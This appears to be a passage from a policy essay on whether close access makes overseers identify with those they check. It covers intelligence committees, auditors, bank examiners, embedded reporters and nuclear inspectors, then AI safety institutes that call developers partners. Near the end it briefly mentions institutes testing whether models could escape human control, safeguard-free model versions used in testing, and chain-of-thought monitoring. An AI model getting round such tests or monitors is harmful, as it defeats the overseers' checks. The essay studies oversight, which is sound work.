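- three cases in which SIS or MI5 paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition;
- 28 cases in which the agencies suggested, planned or agreed to renditions proposed by others;
- 22 cases in which they supplied intelligence that enabled a rendition;
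- 232 cases in which British personnel kept sending questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected, or should have suspected, that a prisoner was being mistreated.

The committee called the payments "simple outsourcing" of things the agencies knew they could not do themselves. It found no evidence that British officers had physically mistreated anyone, and no proof that the agencies had overlooked American abuses as a matter of policy. But it said the agencies "tolerated actions, and took others, that we regard as inexcusable".

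The committee had far more evidence the second time. It took over the work of an earlier inquiry under Sir Peter Gibson, on condition that the government gave it everything Gibson had received and supplied extra staff. It reviewed 40,000 documents, took 50 hours of oral evidence, and heard from three former agency employees who had volunteered. It also met former prisoners, including al-Rawi, whose case it had examined in 2007. It said it had uncovered material no previous inquiry had seen. The agencies may not have lied in 2007, because an agency head who has not searched the old files can honestly give a wrong answer.

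The Justice and Security Act 2013, which strengthened the Intelligence and Security Committee's powers, probably helped. The committee linked the act to its review of "significant amounts of primary material" in its first inquiry afterwards (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2014).

The committee's membership had changed too. Paul Murphy, a former Labour minister, chaired it in 2007, and Dominic Grieve, a Conservative lawyer, chaired it in 2018. Of the nine members in July 2013, only the Marquess of Lothian was still on the committee when the 2018 report came out. So the reversal is weak evidence about whether individual overseers change their minds, though it is better evidence that a committee can reject its earlier conclusion when new members read more of the files.

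The government still limited what they could learn. The committee asked to question 23 SIS officers and planned to ask for a similar number from MI5. The prime minister, Theresa May, imposed restrictions that left it with four officers, none of whom could discuss specific operations. The committee ended the inquiry rather than accept these terms and called its conclusions provisional. The campaign group Reprieve calculated in *Torture Report Exposes the Need for a Judge-led Inquiry* (2018) that the committee had heard about six minutes of oral evidence for each case.

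Nevertheless, the committee went further than some of its critics expected. Two researchers who had studied British involvement for years and given evidence to the inquiry wrote in The Conversation's *The stain of Britain's part in torture and rendition* that the reports were "much harder hitting" than they had expected. They said the committee had found more British involvement in prisoner abuse than they had been able to document. If access had made the members defend the agencies, they would probably have found less.

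### The British committee and PRISM

In the other well-known case, a court corrected the committee. In June 2013 newspapers reported on PRISM, an NSA program for obtaining communications from American internet companies. Some alleged that GCHQ had used it to read people's messages without the authorisation British law required.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Statement on GCHQ's Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme* cleared GCHQ on 17 July 2013. GCHQ had given the committee lists of people who were British or believed to be in Britain and whom it had monitored through its arrangements with the United States, along with their email addresses and other identifiers, and the warrants that covered them. Members chose some of the resulting intelligence reports to read, saw the formal agreements with the Americans, and questioned GCHQ's director. They found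 that a minister had already signed a warrant in every case in which GCHQ sought information from the United States, and called the allegation "unfounded".

The foreign secretary, William Hague, quickly made use of the committee's statement, saying in *Foreign Secretary responds to Intelligence and Security Committee statement on GCHQ* that the committee had cleared GCHQ of illegal activity.

In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, declared in its *Order* (2015) that the rules for obtaining private communications from the Americans had breached the European Convention on Human Rights before disclosures made during the case. It also declared that the rules now complied. Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others* notes that this was the first complaint against the agencies that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen-year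 history.

The committee and the tribunal were answering different questions, so their findings are not a simple contradiction. The committee had asked whether GCHQ used PRISM to get round British warrants. The tribunal found that the rules were unlawful because they were secret, according to *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal*, a press release from Privacy International, one of the groups that brought the case. The tribunal did not find that GCHQ had evaded the warrants, and the arrangements became lawful once the government had disclosed enough about them.

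The committee's members had read the agreements, and their statement said that GCHQ had "rightly" adopted detailed internal policies where the law was vague. Those policies are safeguards to someone who has read them, but the public could not know that they existed. The statement may be an example of the forgetting that Ellsberg described, although the committee may simply have concentrated on the most serious allegation. It did say that it would examine whether the law was adequate.

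The case also shows a limit to what access can achieve. The committee chose its own sample of reports and checked them against the warrants, which is more than most overseers do, but it missed the fault that led the tribunal to rule against the government. Campaigners with no official access exposed that fault, relying largely on documents Snowden leaked.

### What made the difference?

The PRISM ruling was not a change of heart by the committee. The other three cases were, at least for the committee as a body, but they had little in common:

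| | Goldwater, 1984 | Senate study, 2009–14 | British committee, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had gone wrong with the earlier account? | Nobody had clearly told him about the mines | CIA testimony did not match its cables | Earlier inquiries had not seen some of the evidence |
| Did original documents drive the change? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Were the overseers new? | No | Some; there was a new chairman | Mostly |
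| Was the program still running? | Yes | No | No |

In all three cases, the overseers learned something important that the agency had not made clear to them. Goldwater first learned it from a colleague's remark and a newspaper article, and the Senate committee first learned about the tapes from a newspaper. Without those stories, written by journalists who had no secret access, both committees might have gone on trusting what the agencies told them.

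Original documents mattered most where there were many of them and the overseers' own staff read them. Hayden's 2006 briefing did not lead the Senate committee to investigate, but the cables did, even though Hayden had offered them as an adequate substitute for the tapes. Documents are not enough if the overseer asks a narrow question, as the PRISM statement shows. They also don't guarantee agreement, since the Republicans rejected the Senate study's conclusions.

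A committee can turn against a program without new members. Goldwater, for example, changed his mind in a day. New members may help when the old ones would have to admit that they had missed something. In the Senate, however, Rockefeller was the first to send staff to read the cables, although he had more reason than most members to leave the subject alone. He had been vice chairman when only the committee's two leaders received details of the interrogations.

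The last row of the table is more worrying, because the two most thorough investigations dealt mainly with programs that had already ended, so criticism could no longer interrupt them. Goldwater objected to a program that was still running, but mostly because he hadn't been told about it. The British committee also criticised current policy in 2018. It was "unconvinced" that the government recognised the seriousness of rendition, according to Middle East Eye's *UK involved in torture and rendition of terror suspects, say MPs*.

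### Does identification depend on trust?

A defender of the identification theory could say that these overseers felt like insiders and turned on the agencies for treating them as outsiders. Goldwater's letter fits this reading. He called Casey "Bill", wrote as a supporter of the president's policy, and was furious that others had known what he did not. On this view, Feinstein stopped trusting the CIA when she learned that its cables contradicted its director.

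But a chairman with no loyalty to the CIA would also have been angry to learn that something he had denied on the Senate floor was true. Feinstein had a more direct reason to object, because she thought the CIA had tortured people. We can't tell from an overseer's anger at being deceived whether they had identified with the agency or were just doing their job.

The two readings predict different things about what happens next. If an overseer's loyalty depends on trust, she should become supportive again once the agency apologises and starts telling her more, even if she has learned nothing new about the program. The Senate committee's return to supporting the contras is weak evidence for this, because Goldwater and many of his colleagues were due to leave, and the Sandinistas' ties to Moscow gave the others a separate reason to change their minds. The theory also does not easily explain the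 British reversal, because most of the members who wrote the 2018 report had not been on the committee long enough for the agencies to lose their trust the way Casey lost Goldwater's.

These cases show that secret access does not always turn overseers into advocates. They do not rule out that overseers come to identify with the agencies they oversee, because Moynihan and Feinstein criticised programs while speaking warmly of the agencies behind them. The cases are also consistent with the weaker charge that sympathetic overseers need more evidence, or more time, than others would before turning against an agency. The Senate committee published its findings more than eight years after Hayden's first briefing, though the CIA's resistance accounts for some of the delay.

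Nobody can tell from these cases how often overseers turn against a program. People remember them because a chairman swore at a CIA director or a committee published a scandalous report. The famous cases leave out quiet opposition, such as the Senate committee's votes against the satellite program, as well as programs that a committee should have opposed but never examined closely, and mistakes that nobody has leaked. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a list of every program a committee reviewed over some period, including those it approved, but most of that list is still classified. The researcher would also need a way to judge each program without relying on the committee or the agency.

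## What do studies of bank examiners, auditors and embedded reporters show?

Intelligence committees have few members and do most of their work in secret, so it is hard to measure whether access changes them. Researchers have learned more by studying other people who work close to an organisation they have to judge. Auditors depend on a client's managers for explanations, some bank examiners have offices inside banks, and war reporters sometimes live with the soldiers they write about. A good test would measure how close these people are to the organisation and how leniently they treat it, and would rule out that the lenient ones were lenient to begin with, but few studies do all three.

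### Auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors and lenders. If the company wants to count a large sale as income this year and the auditor thinks it belongs in next year's accounts, she can insist on her view or accept the company's.

In 2000 an American standards board listed familiarity with a client as one of five threats to an auditor's independence. But auditors need to know a business to audit it well. Bamber and Iyer therefore studied how strongly auditors identify with their clients, rather than familiarity alone, in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (2007). Auditors who identified more strongly with a client were more inclined to accept its preferred accounting without question. A strong sense of belonging to the profession seemed to protect against this.

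Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found the same pattern among 141 auditors in Sweden, none of whom worked for the four largest international firms. Those who identified with a client were also more likely to do other things that lower audit quality.

These studies come closest to testing the identification theory because they measured identification instead of guessing at it from years of service. But the Swedish auditors reported both their own loyalties and their own leniency, and a survey can't show which came first. An auditor may feel close to a client and accept its positions because the client has proved honest for years. The positions that auditors accepted may also have been right.

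Factors other than identification can also make auditors less objective. In another Swedish survey, of 198 auditors, those who saw a client's managers as inspiring leaders were less objective, and identification explained only part of the link. An inspiring intelligence director might sway a senator in the same way, even if she felt no attachment to his agency.

Bauer argues in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* that a strong professional identity helps only if the auditor has it in mind when she makes a judgement. If so, reminding auditors of their profession before they decide might help. Members of Congress could get a similar reminder of whom they represent, but they have no profession of overseers with its own training and rules.

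France, Germany, Italy and the United States have all made audit firms rotate the partner in charge of a client, so that no partner stays too long. But length of service is a poor measure of how much an auditor identifies with a client. An auditor in her tenth year may like the client's managers more than she did in her first, but she also knows better where they might hide a problem. If her audits are as good as a newcomer's, the two effects may have cancelled out.

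Rotation can also help for a reason unrelated to loyalty. At a commercial bank that regularly moved its loan officers between borrowers, officers who expected to move soon reported more bad news, because they would rather admit a problem themselves than let a successor find it.

### The New York Fed's examiners

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, hired David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how it supervised banks. The New York Fed oversees some of the largest banks in the country, and some of its supervisors worked in those banks' offices. Beim interviewed dozens of New York Fed employees.

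Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, quotes a passage saying that a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. It adds that one supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture. Examiners who worked inside banks relied on good relationships to do their jobs. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks from Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, they often believed that "a non-confrontational style" would help.

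But much of the deference Beim found was towards the examiners' own bosses. Examiners feared contradicting them, and managers weakened findings until everyone could agree. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that some staff blamed a lack of seniority and training. They also said it was demoralising when a bank complained and senior managers didn't back the examiner. An examiner can give way for any of these reasons without feeling loyal to the bank.

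Beim's interviews are detailed but hard to weigh as evidence. He spoke to people just after a financial crisis, when they had reason to look for someone to blame, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked at a distance. His report shows that insiders thought deference was common, but it can't show how much of it came from stationing examiners inside the banks.

Beim advised the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in helping banks comply with regulations, seemed to be one. The New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and fired her after seven months. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed* reports that she sued, claiming that her bosses had retaliated because she would not back down from a negative finding about Goldman. A judge dismissed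 the case in 2014 because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, without deciding whether she was right.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency* reports that on one recording, New York Fed officials discuss a Goldman transaction that one of them calls "legal but shady". In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds" and not for raising concerns about any bank.

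The recordings matter because they captured what supervisors said at the time, whereas Beim's interviewees relied on memory. But they cover only one examiner's meetings about one bank, and she chose what to record. One supervisor called the transaction shady, so he could see a problem with it. If he and his colleagues were too soft on Goldman, his remark fits deference better than identification, since someone who had come to see Goldman's people as his own would probably not have described their deal that way.

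### When examiners take turns

A better test comes from banks that have two supervisors. A state agency and a federal agency take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* compares the ratings that the two agencies gave the same bank. The banks did not choose who examined them in a given period, so weak banks could not skew the comparison by seeking out lenient supervisors.

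Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The state agencies partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. When a federal agency was in charge, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital relative to their risks and made lower profits on their assets. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, which suggests that the federal agencies' strictness was at least partly justified.

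State supervisors are the more local of the two, but the agencies also differ in other ways that could explain their leniency. A state supervisor may have a smaller budget, or worry more about what will happen to local businesses if a bank stops lending. Seru, in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, attributes the gap to the agencies' design and incentives. The schedule rotates agencies rather than individual examiners, so it can't show whether an examiner becomes more lenient after years at the same bank.

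Examiners might also be lenient because they hope to work for a bank later. In the 1930s James Couzens, a Michigan senator, wanted to bar them from taking such jobs. One examiner, Alfred Leyburn, objected that a man entering the service had "nothing to look forward to unless he can go into a bank". Couzens eventually dropped the idea. The study that compared state and federal ratings found no support for the idea that this kind of self-interest explained the states' leniency.

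Closeness has benefits too. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a discussion of recent research, notes that examiners add information the public doesn't have, and that their ratings are more informative when they work on site or nearby. Examiners kept away from banks to protect their independence would probably miss more.

Agencies therefore tend to move examiners around. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, rotates the examiners who lead its teams. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the FDIC had no such rule for the case managers who oversee large banks. Several examiners said managers had overridden their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate support, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. They also described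 informal and possibly inappropriate meetings with banks.

The FDIC is also supposed to review the work of lead examiners who leave for a bank they have examined in the previous 18 months. But GAO found that the FDIC did not collect information about where departing employees were going, so it could not reliably tell whose work to review. These complaints and gaps in procedure do not measure leniency, but they suggest that agencies should worry about managers as well as the examiners who visit the bank.

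### Reporters who lived with soldiers

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American military let more than 600 journalists live and travel with its units. These "embedded" reporters slept beside the soldiers they covered and relied on them for protection. One reporter said, "We absolutely want our unit to be successful."

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, in *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, examined 291 articles in four large American newspapers. The articles came from the first five days of ground operations in Iraq and from the same stage of two earlier campaigns, the 1991 Gulf War and the invasion of Afghanistan. Raters scored how favourable each article was to the military, how trustworthy the troops appeared, and how far it concentrated on particular events and people instead of the wider war:

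| Average score | Embedded | Not embedded | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone towards the military (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Trustworthiness of troops (1–5) | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.40 |
| Focus on particular events (1–5) | 4.56 | 2.82 | 3.60 |

The gap in tone between embedded and other reporters is about one standard deviation, which is large. But the midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average embedded article was close to neutral. This seems to fit the weak form of the charge better than the strong one.

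The raters were four public affairs staff from the Defense Department who were taking a university course. Pfau and colleagues argued that any bias towards the military would have affected both groups of articles. But the raters also had to work out from each article whether its author was embedded, and if they expected embedded reporters to be friendlier, they could have scored those reporters' articles as friendlier. Judging by the number of articles, the table also seems to combine all three wars, so some of the gap may reflect differences between wars.

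Overall, coverage of the Iraq invasion was no more favourable than coverage of the earlier wars, with an average tone of 3.70 for Iraq, 3.50 for Afghanistan and 3.90 for the Gulf War. Embedded reporters may have written kinder articles while other reporters supplied the criticism. Newspaper readers can read both kinds of article, but the public has no second set of reporters inside a classified program to supply criticism.

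*A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) examined 452 articles from the same newspapers. The articles came from three weeks of the invasion and three weeks of the occupation in November 2004. All were about Iraq, so earlier wars could not affect the comparison. This study too found significant differences between embedded and nonembedded coverage in tone and in trust towards military personnel, though military public affairs staff again rated the articles.

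Neither study shows that living with soldiers changed anyone's opinion of the military. Reporters and their editors had some say in who joined a unit, and those who joined may have liked the military more to begin with. Embedded reporters also wrote about different things than other reporters did. An article about a 20-year-old soldier sharing his food is likely to be warmer than one about a bombed market, even if the same person writes both.

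Contexts' *Controlling the Media in Iraq* looks at what the articles covered rather than their tone. Embedded reporters gave readers an insider's view of the soldiers' experience, but embedding largely kept them from covering the war as Iraqis experienced it. An embedded reporter could therefore be fair about everything she saw and still give a misleading picture of the war.

### Inspectors who live near nuclear plants

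The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed "resident inspectors" at American nuclear power plants since 1978. They usually live in the surrounding community. From the start, Congress worried that frequent contact with a plant's staff would make inspectors less objective, so the NRC limited how long each inspector could stay at a plant.

Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, a paper by the agency's top operations official, describes how the limit changed over its first two decades. The NRC changed it again in 2025:

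| Year | Longest normal stay | Main reason for the rule or change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at the plant and a pool of skilled staff |
| From 1998 | 7 years | To save money on moving staff |
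| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984 on the advice of Congress's auditor. The auditor agreed that inspectors should be objective but thought there were better ways to ensure this than moving them on a schedule. Inspectors typically took a year or two to get to know a plant, so a limit of three to five years left them little time to be fully effective.

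Callan said the five-year limit appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but he offered no measurement. The limit may not have affected many of them, because in November 1997 ordinary resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years and senior ones for 2.1. More than a fifth of the inspectors had left the program in the previous year.

A researcher could try to use these changes to test whether long stays make inspectors lenient. If they do, inspectors in their sixth or seventh year should report fewer problems than a newcomer would find at the same plant. But they might also report fewer because the plant had become safer or because they had learned which problems mattered. Comparing their reports with those of visiting specialists who examined the same equipment would help the researcher tell these explanations apart.

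The NRC does not seem to be planning such a test. When it approved the ten-year limit, it asked staff to assess the effect on recruitment and retention (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025), which explains his vote for the change, discusses staffing but does not mention objectivity. In 2026 the agency also decided that resident inspectors, who may now stay longer, would take over some inspections from specialists based elsewhere.

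The NRC does have other safeguards. It discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees, according to its *Resident Inspector Program* (2022). *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires them to spend at least a week a year inspecting another plant. Their NRC managers should watch them at work every year and check, among other things, whether they verify what the plant tells them. The NRC managers also ask the plant's managers for feedback, including whether there have been conflicts over findings. Plant managers could use this to report an inspector who bullies people, but they would probably praise a lenient one.

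One of the NRC's measures, "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", got the worst rating, red, in 2025, which the NRC attributed to a government shutdown. The shutdown may have stopped inspectors from getting experience elsewhere, but it is unlikely to have made them more biased. The measure therefore seems to track experience that might protect objectivity, rather than objectivity itself.

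The NRC's inspector general investigated a complaint that an inspector who had served a full tour at one plant had later returned to work at another plant nearby. The same company ran both plants, and the complaint alleged that the inspector had worked on matters involving that company between the two assignments. NRC OIG (2025) found that one of the jobs in between might have given the appearance of such work, but it found no breach of policy. It also found that the rules were inconsistent, because the NRC had begun allowing repeat tours at the same plant while keeping a seven-year limit on each tour.

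A second case in the same report involved senior managers. In August 2019 they met privately with representatives of the nuclear industry, who asked them to stop a series of fire-hazard experiments. A manager stopped the experiments that day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. The manager may have been persuaded on the merits, since the industry representatives had raised concerns about the test procedures and the manager agreed with them. But moving inspectors from plant to plant would not have prevented the decision.

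### How much of this applies to overseers of secrets?

Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it lets into the company to bank examiners, who work for agencies that can punish a bank. Nuclear inspectors can likewise report violations to an agency with the power to enforce its rules. Even so, the New York Fed's examiners relied on friendly relations to get information. Legal power therefore doesn't remove the temptation that led Mike Rogers to promise intelligence agencies his support if they kept him informed. An overseer with less power has more reason to make that kind of bargain.

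These occupations also have written standards. A supervisor can compare an auditor's decision with accounting rules, or ask a second examiner to rate the same bank. Congress has rules about which records the NSA may collect, but no standard for how many foiled plots would justify collecting them. A senator could give the agency too much credit for years without violating any standard, and a researcher would struggle to show that it was too much.

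It is also easier to find out whether a bank examiner was right than whether an intelligence overseer was. If a bank fails six months after an examiner rates it highly, the mistake is public. Researchers studying state and federal ratings could therefore use bank failures to check whether leniency mattered. With a surveillance program, nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without it, and the agency may classify the evidence of its mistakes. So if closeness does distort an intelligence overseer's judgement, she is less likely than a bank examiner to discover it and correct herself.

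On the other hand, a member of an intelligence committee may not be very close to the agencies she oversees. An examiner with a desk at Goldman Sachs meets its employees every day, and an embedded reporter depends on soldiers to stay alive. A committee member attends briefings between other duties and may seldom come in to read the documents. The findings about identification probably apply better to the committees' staff, who work on intelligence full time and have often come from the agencies.

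Rotation may transfer best, provided that newcomers examine the old evidence. A loan officer has reason to be honest if a successor will soon read the same files, but a new member of an intelligence committee may never look at a program that her predecessors approved. The British committee did re-examine rendition in a second inquiry, and its members, almost all of them new, reached a much harsher verdict than the committee had in 2007.

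## What does it mean that AI safety institutes call developers their partners?

Unlike bank and nuclear regulators, the British and American institutes that test AI models cannot punish a company for refusing to cooperate. They test what the companies agree to show them, and they call those companies their partners. A critic could take the word "partners" as a sign that the testers already identify with the people they have to check.

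### What the institutes are for

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers expected the institute's early tests to examine whether a model could help criminals or weapon-makers, how it might harm society, how easily people could break its safeguards, and whether it could escape human control.

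Ministers wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. But at the time, companies ran most tests of the most advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers therefore wanted AISI to check the companies with evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". The public can hold AISI to that standard, even though AISI cannot force a company to do anything.

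The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets measurement standards. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from "safety". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

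NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assesses foreign models, and helps companies write voluntary standards. It also represents the United States abroad to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

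That last duty makes CAISI partly an advocate for the industry it tests. The administration assigned it this role, so CAISI would have it even if no tester had grown fond of a company. A CAISI official who argues against a foreign safety rule may therefore be following instructions.

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so unlike audit firms, they don't depend on fees from the companies they examine. The AI Security Institute has a much larger budget, at £66 million a year, and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

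### What have the companies agreed to?

AISI has depended on the companies' consent from the start. Before it opened, leading developers had promised its predecessor, a government task force, priority access. Ministers could say only that they would seek the same access for the new institute. By August 2024 AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

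That month Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* shows that the institute would get major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

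Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

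The British agreements cover much more than testing. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides discuss using OpenAI's models in justice, defence and education, and OpenAI's possible part in building data infrastructure. Only the last section concerns AISI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. Under the same memorandum, which lasts 36 months, the company is also to explore a version of Gemini for government departments and develop another based on England's national curriculum. Neither memorandum is legally binding.

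This mixture gives ministers a reason unrelated to safety to stay on good terms with the companies. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argues that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour it. Both memoranda include clauses meant to limit this danger by separating the partnership from decisions about government purchases. Even if those clauses work, AISI belongs to the department that signed the memoranda, so an embarrassing test result could be awkward for the department's ministers.

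A congressional intelligence committee can insist on much more than either institute can:

| | Intelligence committee | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a legal right to secrets? | Yes, the law requires agencies to keep it informed | No | No |
| Who can end its access? | Congress, by changing the law, though agencies can be evasive | Any developer, and in practice the US government | Any developer |
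| Who controls publication? | The committee can vote to publish; if the president objects, the full chamber can decide | The institute shares what it considers appropriate | The administration, which halted its reports in June 2026 |
| What power does it have? | Subpoenas, and votes on laws and budgets | It can only advise | It can only advise |
| Where do staff come from? | Often from the agencies, and some return | Companies, universities, nonprofits and government | Include former company researchers |

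### How Britain lost access and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without letting AISI test it first. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

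The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to a senior American official, the White House wanted US systems secured before partners received the models. That spring, the commerce secretary had invited the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and another White House official to help manage CAISI, the American testing body, according to a report in The Information that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises.

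On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) adds that companies could again share models with AISI without coming into conflict with the administration. The restriction may have lasted longer than 17 days, since the White House made its request before the press learned of it.

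Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the news the next day. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had got ministers and technology executives talking. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

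AISI therefore needs the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the companies. But the episode doesn't show that testers lose access for criticising a company. American officials said the request was about the security of American systems, and no AISI finding was involved. OpenAI had also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, before releasing it that month.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had to explain the loss of Mythos 5.1 to Parliament. In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, he pointed out that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. He wrote that AISI was "in daily conversation with industry partners", including Anthropic, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test a range of important models. He does not criticise Anthropic in the passages that ITPro and Mint quote.

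A critic could read the letter as an overseer defending the company that had just shut him out. De Zoete may also have been careful because he wanted access to the next model, or because civil servants seldom attack a company in a letter to an MP. His point about other foreign organisations was relevant because it suggested that Anthropic had not singled AISI out. The letter is much milder than the one Barry Goldwater sent the CIA in 1984, but Goldwater was a senator and could expect the agency to need him again.

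### Does the word "partner" show identification?

The strongest case for reading something into the word "partner" comes from December 2025, when AISI and Google DeepMind announced their new research agreement on the same day. AISI titled its announcement *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, and the company titled its own *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), so a reader could not tell from the titles alone which organisation was testing the other.

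The agreement also brought their staff closer together. AISI promised that the teams would share data and ideas, publish jointly and do dedicated work together. One subject was how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that the model isn't behaving as intended. Researchers who write papers together, share technical interests and want AI to be safe have ample opportunity to form the kind of shared identity that Kwak thinks swayed bank regulators.

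However, the government used this language before the institute had any relationships to protect. The 2023 founding paper has a section headed "Partnerships", which covers AI companies as well as foreign governments, universities, campaign groups and the security services. The American and British governments later described CAISI and AISI as partners with "a shared mission", in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. Officials call almost everyone they work with a partner, so the word is weak evidence of how they feel about any one of them.

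On the day in August 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said she looked forward to "beginning our technical collaborations" with them. Access could not yet have changed her loyalties, so her words are better evidence of how governments designed the institutes than of how access affected their staff.

CAISI's language became friendlier to industry after 2024, but the testers' contact with developers is a poor explanation because the Trump administration ordered the change and chose the new name and duties. A better test of whether testers come to identify with developers would compare how individual testers wrote about a company before they took the job, in their first months, and after several years of working with the company's staff.

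Calling developers partners is better evidence of a risk of co-responsibility. In 2023 ministers said the institute would have no responsibility for release decisions. AISI now says its close work with companies lets it "support their safety-related decisions". It can do that without making the decisions, but its staff may still feel responsible for the result. Suppose an AISI researcher helps a company design a way of monitoring its models, and a year later has to judge whether the company's monitoring is good enough. If she decides it isn't, she is partly criticising her own work, which can be uncomfortable even if she doesn't like the company.

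### What a tester gains by cooperating

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a tester with no legal right to access models has to be agreeable. If AISI described its relationship with Google DeepMind as policing, the company could stop sending models. Goodwill can also get testers access that a legal duty might not. A law could require a company to hand over a model but still let it send the version with all its safeguards. Developers give CAISI versions without safeguards, which are more useful for finding out what a model could do if someone misused it.

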